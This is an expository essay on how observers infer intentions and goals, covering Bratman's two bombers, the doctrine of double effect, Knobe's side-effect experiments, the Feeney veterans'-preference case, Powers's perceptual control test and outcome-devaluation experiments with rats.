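An observer often can't rely on the agent's answers. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, looked instead at how an intention affects the rest of a person's planning. In *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he compared two pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children to terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. In an extract in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman specifies that both missions would weaken the enemy equally and says he is mainly interested in the commonsense psychology of the case rather than its morality.

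Bratman described three marks of an intended result, one of which is that the agent looks for means to it. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is full and which bomb would bring down its roof. Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to destroy the plant.

An agent who intends a result also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose each pilot is considering a troop movement that would frighten the enemy into evacuating the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it or give up his original plan. Strategic Bomber can both order the troop movement and bomb the plant, and he'd presumably be relieved that the children were evacuated.

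An agent also adjusts his efforts to secure a result he intends. If the children move to another building on the morning of the raid, Terror Bomber changes his target, while Strategic Bomber still flies to the plant.

The children's deaths have all of these marks for Terror Bomber and none for Strategic Bomber, although both pilots are equally sure that the deaths will happen. An example from Anscombe's book, which Thompson also describes, helps explain why certainty makes no difference. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, listing what he puts in his basket. If his list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective corrects the list. Strategic Bomber is in the detective's position because, if the children survive, his forecast was wrong but nothing has gone wrong with his plan.

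Bratman's marks mostly concern what the pilots *would* do. If the children stay where they are and nobody suggests moving any troops, an observer may have to change something to see the difference between the pilots. The marks also suit agents who make plans. Kira might follow the picture of the bacon across the screen, but she probably doesn't rule out one plan because it conflicts with another.

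In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the story of the two pilots leaves too much open about their psychologies and the worlds they live in. If the worlds differ in other ways, such as whether the enemy still has a munitions plant afterwards, those differences might explain why people judge the pilots differently. This is a serious objection to using the pair to show that intention makes a moral difference. It is a weaker objection to Bratman's use of them, since we can fill in the missing details any way we like and then ask what each pilot would do if the children moved.

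### Would the agent drop the effect if it could?

Philosophers mostly use the two pilots to discuss the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains it, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. It is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary.

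A traditional Catholic version sets four conditions:

- The act must be good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The agent must not will the bad effect, and should get the good effect without it if possible.
- The bad effect must not be what produces the good one.
- The good effect must be desirable enough to make up for the bad one.

The doctrine therefore doesn't excuse a harm merely because nobody wanted it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she wants only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, argues that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. The police chief doesn't intend the beatings, but fails this requirement by not stopping them when it would be easy to do so.

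The instruction to do without the bad effect if possible suggests testing intention by asking whether the agent would drop the effect if it could. Leah Libresco Sargeant's question about institutions was a version of this test. Strategic Bomber would gladly use a bomb that spared the school, and a bus company would take a cleaner engine that cost no more and ran as well.

Taken literally, though, the test gives the wrong answer about means. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life would much rather prescribe a pill, but she still intends to amputate. Terror Bomber may also hate what he is doing and wish he could frighten the enemy with leaflets instead. It's better to hold the rest of the plan fixed and ask whether the plan would still work without the effect. If the bombs fell as planned and the children somehow survived, Strategic Bomber's plan would have worked and Terror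 Bomber's would apparently have failed.

The test also needs care when people don't mind an effect either way. A factory owner might turn down a free filter for his smoking chimney because he couldn't be bothered to fit it. That would show that he doesn't care about the smoke, but showing that he wanted it would require some sign that he'd miss it.

Asking whether the plan would still work without the effect leads to what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber needs only for the enemy to believe the children are dead until the war is over. If the children then got up unharmed, his plan would have worked just as well. On this argument, he intends only that they seem dead, and their deaths are a side effect. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, states the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out, on closer examination,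 to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

Bennett's argument proves less than it seems to, because a means can be replaceable and still be a means. Terror Bomber can make the children seem dead only by killing them, so he has to look for a way of killing them. If he had a gas that caused a deathlike sleep, he might use it, but he would be changing his means, as a surgeon does when a new drug makes an operation unnecessary.

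This answer doesn't help with every case. Catholic writers have used the doctrine to allow a doctor to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman, while forbidding an abortion to save the mother's life. But the death of the foetus doesn't seem to help the mother in either operation, so it is hard to see why it would be a side effect of one and not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

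Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. Terror Bomber does this to the children and Strategic Bomber doesn't, so we don't need to decide whether Terror Bomber intends them to die or only to seem dead. Quinn's proposal creates a problem for defenders of the traditional doctrine, who say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm as a means. It seems we should say the same when the soldier does it himself. If so, the doctrine can't explain why his act is permissible.

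Delaney's defence of the doctrine relies on the commonsense concept of intention instead of a new principle. That reliance is attractive because few people outside philosophy would deny that Terror Bomber intended to kill the children. It also makes the doctrine depend on how people use the concept, which psychologists and philosophers have since tested.

### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, only about making as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except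 that the programme will help the environment, and does. Knobe then asked each person whether the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment or, in the second story, intentionally helped it.

Most people who read about the harm (82%) said that the chairman had done it intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said the same. The chairman has the same knowledge and indifference in both stories, so Bentham would have to call both effects obliquely intentional, and Anscombe would probably call neither intentional. The chairman's excuse is close to the one given by the man at the pump in Anscombe's example. Most people accepted this excuse only when the effect was good.

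Knobe found a similar pattern in a second experiment, with 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad there, knowing that this will move the soldiers into the line of fire (the harmful version) or out of it (the helpful version). In the harmful version, 77% said that he brought about this effect intentionally, compared with 30% in the helpful one. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain why people more often called the harmful effects intentional, because the more praise or blame people gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional. That correlation would also appear if people blamed the chairman because they already thought he had acted intentionally.

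The experiments were small, but the result has held up well. *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, by Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, lists replications with other stories, languages and groups of people, and with concepts other than intentional action.

Researchers disagree about what causes the Knobe effect. *The Knobe Effect*, a review by Adam Feltz, divides their explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Knobe's own explanation is that moral considerations help determine when people call an action intentional. Edouard Machery, in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), suggested that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. He used a story with no moral content, in which a man buys a smoothie. Most people said the man intentionally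 paid an extra dollar when the price had gone up, but far fewer said he intentionally got a free commemorative cup. However, paying the dollar is arguably a means of getting the drink, so it may not be a good parallel to the chairman's pollution.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered an explanation that doesn't require revising the concept of intentional action. They argued that people say the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing him, which they don't want to do. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to confirm this. They asked people whether they agreed that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but that he did it knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. People tended to agree, perhaps because they could now condemn him without calling the harm intentional.

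Sytsma and colleagues doubted this, because the statement combines several claims and people may have agreed with it just to express blame. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, covering every combination of whether the chairman acted intentionally and whether he was to blame. About 52% put "intentionally, and to blame" first, and 21% put "not intentionally, but to blame" first. In another study, 54 people rated the chairman's blame before separately rating whether he had acted intentionally. They still tended to say that he had, and none of them blamed him while denying that he had acted intentionally. The participants had answered an advertisement for a free personality test, and around 70% of them were women, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. But if people were calling the harm intentional only to condemn the chairman, some of them should have stopped once they had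 condemned him.

In a further study, half of the 50 people who rated all four statements together agreed both that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and that he had *not* harmed it intentionally but was to blame. Some may have been careless, but Sytsma and colleagues tentatively suggest that people use "intentionally" in two senses. In the wide sense, it's enough to do something knowingly and in a way that deserves blame. In the narrow sense, one has to want the result or choose it as a means. In an earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, people who said that the chairman had acted intentionally tended to mention what he knew, while those who denied it tended to mention his motives. That fits the suggestion, though it could also mean that different people have different concepts of intentional action.

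"He harmed the environment intentionally" need not mean "he started the programme in order to harm the environment". Knobe asked only about the first claim, and someone can accept it and reject the second without contradiction. This fits Bratman's view that people can bring about some side effects intentionally without intending them. The chairman says he is after profit, and nothing in the story suggests that he would look for another way to pollute if this one failed.

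The results are more of a problem for the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who steers a runaway trolley into a workman to save a rare wildflower, and another who does it to save five people. Some readers may feel that only the first person intended the workman's death, although the death is no more useful to one plan than to the other. If disapproval affects what people classify as intended, they can't use that classification as neutral evidence that an act was wrong. The same caution applies to anyone who calls the bad results of a housing policy intentional and concludes that they were its purpose.

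### The Massachusetts veterans' preference

Judges sometimes have to decide whether a foreseen effect was intended. Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for twelve years and took several examinations for better jobs. In 1971 she got the second-highest mark for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. Under state law, veterans who passed an examination ranked above almost all other candidates, whatever their marks, and they could use this advantage as often as they liked for life. It applied to about 60% of the state's public jobs. Over 98% of Massachusetts veterans were men, largely because the United States had never drafted women. Feeney sued, and her case reached the Supreme Court as *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979).

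The Constitution forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Three years earlier, the Court had held that a neutral law that affects racial groups unequally violates this rule only if the unequal effect can be traced to a discriminatory purpose. A lower court had sided with Feeney because it considered the effect on women too inevitable to be unintended. One of its judges conceded that the legislature hadn't wished to harm women, but thought the law shut them out as surely as a coin with tails up has heads down.

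The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, agreed that the legislators must have known that most veterans were men, and said it would be disingenuous to call the effect on women unintended in the sense of unforeseeable. But he held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness. The legislature must have chosen the law at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Stewart was in effect requiring what Bentham called direct intention.

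Stewart found no evidence of that. The law had always covered women who served, and in 1943 the legislature extended it to members of an unofficial women's auxiliary corps. The first version in this form, from 1896, helped a small group of ageing Civil War veterans and had little effect on women's job prospects. The law also put many men at a disadvantage. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, put the number disadvantaged at 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women.

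In a footnote to the majority opinion, Stewart accepted that a harm this inevitable supports a strong inference that somebody wanted it, but he called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Bratman's example of the pilots suggests that even this inference may be too strong. Strategic Bomber is certain that the children will die, but his certainty is no evidence that he wants them to. Inevitable harm is better evidence of a purpose when the agent could have reached its stated goal without causing that harm.

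Justice Marshall's dissent, which Justice Brennan joined, relied partly on such alternatives. Marshall pointed out that wanting to help veterans doesn't rule out wanting to hold women back, since legislators often act for more than one reason. Bentham had also allowed for an act with several directly intended results. Because reliable evidence of private intentions is rare, Marshall wanted courts to consider how severe, inevitable and foreseeable an effect was, and what else the state could have done. He thought the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice when the foreseeable effect was this lopsided.

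Marshall argued that Massachusetts hadn't proved it. Only four states had a preference this strong, while most others and the federal government added points to veterans' marks or used veteran status to break ties. The law also fitted its stated aims badly. One aim was to help veterans readjust to civilian life, but of the 95 veterans with known discharge dates on the lists for jobs Feeney wanted, 64 had left the forces before 1960. Until 1971 the law also exempted any request for staff "especially calling for women". In practice this exemption left women with low-grade clerical and secretarial jobs. Marshall took this to show that legislators knew how the preference affected women and wanted to soften the effect only in work that women traditionally did.

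The argument from alternatives is weaker than it looks. A few extra points would also have helped veterans less, so a legislature that cared only about veterans might well have chosen the absolute preference. The exemption is stronger evidence, since it shows that legislators had women's jobs in mind. The majority answered that the exemption dated from 1896 and merely preserved the existing practice of hiring by sex. That explains why it was introduced, but not why later legislatures kept it for 75 years. Even so, they could have kept it because they held conventional views about women's work, without wanting the preference to keep women out of other jobs.

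With evidence this mixed, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Feeney lost because the majority required her to show that the legislature wanted to exclude women, and she couldn't. Under Marshall's rule the state would have lost, because it couldn't show that sex had played no part. The law review article *Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) argued that the decision had made discriminatory intent virtually useless as a test of race and sex discrimination. That may be too strong, but legislators who want to exclude a group seldom say so in the record, and the majority's rule makes it hard to win on the effects alone.

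## How can a purpose be found by disturbing a system?

An observer can often investigate the purpose of an animal or a machine by interfering with it and watching what it does next. Bratman's two pilots would behave alike until somebody moved the children, and then only Terror Bomber would change his target. The judges in Feeney's case couldn't run a similar test, because they couldn't repeat the Massachusetts legislature's decision with as many women veterans as men to see whether it would pass the same law.

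Engineers had a practical interest in this kind of behaviour during the Second World War. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the founding article of cybernetics to Norbert Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

### Steering by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call active behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admit that "may interpret" is vague, but they give examples. They count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful but not a clock, because the clock's hands aren't moving towards a final condition, even though its designer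 had a purpose.

The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. Signals from the target show how far off course it is, and the steering mechanism acts to reduce that error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. Their account avoids an old puzzle about purposes, which is how a future event could cause a present one. The torpedo's present error turns the rudder, whether or not the torpedo ever hits anything.

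Some purposeful behaviour is too fast to correct along the way. A snake strikes at a frog before any further signal from its eyes could alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, because the snake needed a signal from the frog at some point in order to aim.

Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine chasing a moving light turns too far, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The article compares this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. An observer can still see what the patient was trying to do, because each swing corrects the previous one. So the 1943 account can handle at least some failures, those where the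 goal is present and its signals get through.

### Many routes to one end

Later writers looked for signs of a goal that don't depend on a particular mechanism. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, used two, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to a result if the system reaches it from different starting points or by different routes. Behaviour is *persistent* if the system compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays on course for the result. A hunting falcon's behaviour is both plastic and persistent, because the falcon heads for its prey from wherever it is in the field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

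Nagel's favourite example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

A marble in a bowl behaves in much the same way, rolling back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent of each other, apart from the balance that the system itself creates. In a steam engine, for example, the governor's arms could have any spread at any engine speed until someone connects the two. Bedau replies in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble's behaviour also depends on an arrangement, because the marble no longer returns if someone shatters the bowl. A pendulum with a steel bob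 and a magnet underneath has two independent forces pulling it back to rest, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

One could also accept the marble as goal-directed to a very small degree, since it recovers only from pushes that leave it inside the bowl. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, because they later seemed to count a magnetic compass as purposeful. This view is consistent, but it counts so many things as goal-directed that calling a dog goal-directed tells us little about the dog. A better way to exclude the marble is to ask whether the system senses how far it is from the result and acts on what it senses.

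### The missing bacon

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the feedback account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). In a note, he complains that its proponents never define "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. When Kira, the husky, puts her tongue on the television, the tongue reaches a definite spatial relationship with the glass, so the definition doesn't identify the bacon rather than the wet screen as her goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener grumbled in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper.

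Tugby credits Taylor with an early version of a more damaging objection, that the goal may not exist. Scientists can search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. If feedback means receiving signals from the goal, their search can't involve feedback, because a nonexistent element sends no signals. The same problem arises with Kira, since the light and sound that reach her come from a television and not from bacon. A defender could say that the picture is her goal object, and that she uses its position to guide her tongue. But then she achieves her goal with her first lick, and bacon plays no part in the explanation. The natural answer is that she mistakes the picture for food, which requires something inside her that can be wrong about the world.

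The goal may also exist but be out of reach. Israel Scheffler, another American philosopher, described a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at a door that never opens. Accounts based on plasticity and persistence identify a goal from cases in which similar systems reach it, and the critic Lowell Nissen called them theories of "trial and success". Kira has presumably never got bacon from a television, but her goal could be identified from other occasions when she has gone after bacon and eaten it. A creature that always fails has no such successes. Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's invented example of a bird of prey that is trying to kill but systematically only wounds its victims, so its record suggests that its goal is to wound.

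Scheffler's remaining objection is that too many goals fit the same behaviour. A cat crouching at a mousehole when nothing comes out could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Tugby's own example is his baby son, who cried at night while his parents slept through it. The boy may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and since he got none of them, the crying alone doesn't show which. Kira's licking would fit a wish for bacon, a liking for the taste of the glass, an interest in things that move, or a habit of doing whatever makes her owner laugh.

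Asking what an animal would have done in other circumstances doesn't reliably identify its goal. A cat waiting for a mouse would have chased one that came out, but Scheffler points out that it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, though it wasn't crouching there for cream. The test can also miss a goal the animal does have. If the cat's owner offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat might ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. Likewise, Scheffler's dog might decide to stay in the cave if it felt freezing air through the open door. Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" would be circular, because it uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is.

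These cases are a serious problem for anyone who wants to *define* a goal by what the system would do, but they matter less to someone who only wants evidence of the goal. One offer of cream shows little, but an observer could also block the hole or move the smell of mice to the other side of the room. If the cat follows the smell, a wish for cream can't explain where it crouches. Similarly, Marken (2021) points out in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a mother works out why her infant is crying by testing her guesses, seeing whether it wants feeding, cleaning or comforting. Tugby's baby was hard to interpret because everyone was asleep, so nobody tested any guesses.

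### Powers's test

William T. Powers, an American control engineer, made this everyday method into a formal procedure. He had worked with feedback devices during and after the war, and thought the cyberneticists had applied feedback to living things wrongly. In his *perceptual control theory*, organisms act to keep their perceptions close to *reference values* that they set themselves (Mansell and Carey, 2015, *A perceptual control revolution?*). For example, people control how much light reaches their eyes by narrowing their pupils, turning their heads, moving into the shade or putting on sunglasses, actions that have little in common apart from their effect on the light.

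A *controlled variable* is a quantity that a system keeps near a set value by acting against whatever disturbs it. Powers's test for finding one goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Work out how far some disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing, and then apply the disturbance.
3. See how far the variable actually moves. If it moves the full distance, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, check that the system's own actions cancelled the disturbance.
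4. Check that the system can sense the variable, for instance by blocking the sense it would have to use. Control should then fail.
5. If the guess fails at any point, change it and start again.

The check on sensing excludes the marble. It does come back when someone pushes it, but it has no sense to block.

Revising a guess about a system's goal often means separating two variables that usually go together. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. In nature, the light around them varies with other things, such as the oxygen supply. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, quotes Wright as saying that experiments with artificial light show the goal to be fairly constant light, while the function is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be something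 like avoiding predators. Either way, a lamp changes the light without changing the oxygen or the predators, so an experimenter can tell which of them the plankton are following.

An experimenter could slide the picture of the bacon from one corner of the screen to another. If Kira's tongue followed it, she would be controlling the distance between her tongue and the picture, not the wetness of a particular patch of glass. Turning off the picture but leaving the sizzling on would show whether she was using sight to guide her tongue. Neither experiment would show that she wanted to eat the bacon, since a dog that liked chasing pictures would behave the same way in both.

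Powers had an explanation for results like this. In his theory, control systems form a hierarchy, in which the higher ones act by setting the reference values of those below. A tennis player who wants to win sets herself to keep the ball in the court and away from her opponent, and those aims in turn govern how she moves. The test may therefore find a means before it finds the goal. To get further up, an observer has to disturb something at a higher level, such as the dog's hunger. (Experimenters who study animal learning do this by making a food unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it.)

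### A worked example

Suppose that someone is using a joystick to hold a cursor on a target, while a computer keeps pushing the cursor sideways. Let *c* be the cursor's distance from the target in centimetres, with positive numbers to the right. Let *d* be the computer's push and *o* the movement that the joystick adds, so that

c = o + d.

The person compares the cursor's position with a reference value *r*, which is where they want it, and moves the joystick in proportion to the error:

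o = G(r − c).

The number *G* is the *gain*, or how strongly the person responds to each centimetre of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives c = Gr − Gc + d, and collecting the terms in *c* gives

c = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

If the person wants the cursor exactly on the target, *r* is 0. Let the gain be 50 and the push 10 centimetres to the right. If nobody touched the joystick, the cursor would move 10 centimetres. When the person uses the joystick, the cursor settles 10/51 centimetres (about 0.2) from the target, and the joystick contributes about −9.8 centimetres.

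The same calculation works if the person secretly prefers to hold the cursor 3 centimetres to the right of the target. The cursor then settles at about 2.9 without the push and 3.1 with it, again a change of 0.2. An observer who tries several pushes can therefore tell that the person is controlling the cursor's position and roughly where they want it.

(The formula says only where the cursor settles, and it may never settle. Someone who reacts late and too strongly will overshoot in both directions, like the patient with the glass of water.)

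The most visible change in the example is the joystick's 9.8 centimetres of movement, but the person is controlling the cursor, which barely moves. *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*, a set of slides on military uses of the theory, says that successful control is hard to see because its useful effect is to cancel a disturbance and leave things as they were. Its side effects don't cancel anything, so they remain visible. For example, noise and radar reflections reveal an army moving a vehicle into position, and stealth technology is an attempt to reduce them. A similar difficulty arises with the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", since the behaviour an observer most easily notices may be a side effect of the system keeping something else steady.

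### What happened with real joysticks

Powers published experiments of this kind in 1978. In Mansell and Carey's account, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in a state they wanted, such as staying in one place or moving at a certain speed, while a computer disturbed it at random. Their joystick movements typically had little correlation with the cursor position they saw, but they had a high correlation with the disturbance they opposed, which allowed the computer to infer which variable a person was controlling.

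The first result looks paradoxical, since people were presumably steering by what they saw. In the worked example, the joystick moves in strict proportion to the cursor, so the correlation between them would be a perfect −1. Small errors in judging the cursor's position can remove that correlation. Suppose that the pushes vary at random with a typical size of 10 centimetres, and that the person's errors are also random, with a typical size of about 1.4 centimetres. With a gain of 50, the cursor still stays within about 1.4 centimetres of the target most of the time. Its remaining movement comes from both leftover disturbance and the person's errors, which have opposite effects on the correlation between cursor and joystick. With these numbers the effects cancel and the correlation is zero, while the correlation between push and joystick is about −0.99.

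An experimenter who looked only at what people saw and what they did would then find no connection between the two, and might wrongly conclude that the cursor had nothing to do with the behaviour. This is a good reason to measure disturbances, even for someone uninterested in the rest of Powers's theory.

The high correlation shows what the person was controlling, but it is weaker evidence for the theory itself because it reveals little about how they did it. The cursor's position is the sum of the push and the joystick movement, so anybody who keeps the cursor still, by whatever mental process, has to move the joystick against the push. Better evidence for the theory comes from Richard Marken, who repeated the experiments with other variables and built computer models whose behaviour correlated extremely highly with that of individual participants. LessWrong's summary of the theory mentions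 critics who think one such success may have come from adjusting the model's parameters until it fitted.

The disturbance can also come from another animal. Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell filmed rats and cockroaches whose companions were trying to steal their food. In the footage, the animal with the food varied its movements from frame to frame to keep a minimum distance from the thief. A list of its turns and steps would look chaotic, but the distance stayed fairly steady.

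### Where the test runs out

Powers's test is least reliable with systems that control things badly. If the gain in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 50, a push of 10 centimetres would move the cursor 6.7 centimetres. An observer who checked only whether the cursor stayed put would conclude that nobody was controlling it. But the joystick would still have moved 3.3 centimetres against the push, so it's worth looking for opposition even when it falls far short of cancelling the disturbance. Looking for partial opposition helps with the struggling patient and with an intelligence agency that keeps trying and failing to catch spies, but not with Kira's bacon, because her licking does nothing to bring food closer.

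An observer can also mistake a similar variable for the one the system controls. *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion* recommends disturbing slightly different variables to see which one the system restores most precisely, but says there is no easy way round the problem. It also warns that testing an opponent can be dangerous, because a probe reveals something about the person who makes it. It compares this to bouncing sound off a submarine, whose crew always knows when this happens but can't tell when someone is only listening for its engines.

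The usual obstacle to experimenting on institutions is ethical. Researchers may not infect a hospital's patients to see whether the hospital tries to bring its cure rate back up. They can wait for a flu outbreak or a budget cut instead, but then they can't choose the disturbances, and two variables they want to separate may change together.

This test works best on goals that a system has to keep pursuing, like staying in a lane or holding a temperature. Some goals don't last long enough for it. Once Sir Walter Tyrrel had released his arrow, moving the stag or the king could not reveal which one he meant to hit. The snake's strike is almost as brief, but an experimenter with many snakes could move the frog before each strike, whereas Tyrrel's shot could not be repeated.

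Critics have the most doubts about abstract goals. In a review of Powers's main book on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, the reviewer finds Powers persuasive about muscles and posture. He had noticed that he kept the right distance from the car in front by making small corrections without thinking about them. He is much less convinced that a person could control something like "communism" this way. If Lenin were controlling how communist he was, taking away his pen and paper should make him do more of some other communist thing. If he didn't, a supporter of the theory could say that he had really been controlling his social status, and might now pursue it by becoming a rock star. The reviewer concludes that claims about these higher levels can't be proved or disproved.

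That seems right about the general claim that Lenin was controlling *something*, but it is too pessimistic about particular guesses. In the reviewer's example, Lenin eats a lot of chocolate, and someone closes the local chocolate shop. If he eats cupcakes instead, the guess that he was controlling his chocolate intake is wrong. Guesses about abstract goals are harder to tell apart. One commenter replied that the experiment with the pen had already taken place, and linked to an article about Lenin writing in invisible ink. But a man who wanted to be admired by other communists might have done the same.

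## How do experiments tell a goal from a habit or a reflex?

Moving the picture of the bacon would show what guides Kira's tongue, but not whether she is trying to get bacon. The sight and sound of frying meat might simply trigger licking, as a puff of air triggers a blink. In a *reflex* like this, the stimulus triggers the movement regardless of the result. The licking might also be a *habit*, a response that a situation triggers because the response has often been rewarded there. In either case, Kira could look just like a dog that wants bacon and thinks there is some on the glass. Psychologists have faced the same problem with rats, chicks and pigeons, usually using a lever or a lit disc instead of a television.

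### Belief and desire

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they proposed in 1990, under which an animal's act is goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the act causes a certain outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The animal doesn't have to be able to put the belief into words. Butterfill's *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes a later definition by Dickinson, which replaces the belief with a representation of how the act and the outcome are causally related, and the desire with a representation of the outcome's current value to the animal.

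Experimenters can test for the desire and the belief separately. A rat that presses a lever because it wants the food should press less once it stops wanting the food. A rat that presses because it believes pressing produces food should press less once pressing stops producing it. A habit or reflex should continue in both cases, at least for a while.

This is a stricter standard than Powers's test for a controlled variable. A torpedo that corrects its course passes Powers's test, but it has no separate record of what its rudder does or of what hitting the ship is worth. Heyes and Dickinson want a strict standard because people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything, including sunflowers that turn towards the sun. They also point out that evolution fits an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings, so even a reflex will normally look sensible there. An experimenter therefore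 has to create an unusual situation in which the reflex is no longer the sensible response.

### Making the food unattractive

*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes an early attempt to tell a goal from a habit, from the laboratory of the American psychologist Edward Tolman. Rats ran through a maze nine times for bran mash, which they liked. On the tenth run they found sunflower seed, which they liked less, and on the eleventh they ran more slowly. Tolman concluded that they had expected bran mash. But on the older theory of habits, a poor reward weakens the link between a situation and a movement, so the seed could have weakened a habit of running even if the rats expected nothing.

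Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, avoided this problem by changing how much rats liked a food while keeping the changed food away from the lever. Their method, known as *outcome devaluation*, had three steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type, which came whether or not they pressed.
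2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness, so that the rats came to dislike it. In the experimental group this was the food that the rats had earned by pressing. In the control group it was the other food.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced any food.

Rats that had stopped liking the food they got by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had stopped liking the other food. Adams and Dickinson got this result twice, once when the two foods came on separate days and once when they alternated within a session.

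The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it did, a rat could press it, taste food it now disliked, and learn on the spot to stop, so even a habit would fade. When no food comes, a rat can learn only that pressing no longer works, and both groups learn that equally. The difference between the groups must come from two things the rats had learned separately: that this lever produces this food and that this food is nasty. The control group rules out the possibility that illness simply makes rats less active. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

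Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the comparison within each animal. As Blaisdell describes it, each rat learned both to press a lever and to pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After the experimenters paired one of these rewards with illness, the rat did less of the action that had earned that reward and carried on with the other. A general loss of appetite can't explain this. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result without illness, by letting rats fill up on one of two flavoured drinks for an hour before the test.

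A rat may not know that it has come to dislike a food until it tastes the food again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They made half of the rats ill right after a session with the sugar water, and the other half six hours later, too late to make them dislike it. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats made ill right away performed the final action less than the others did, but the earlier action just as much. In a second experiment, some rats tasted the sugar water again before the test, and they performed the earlier action less too.

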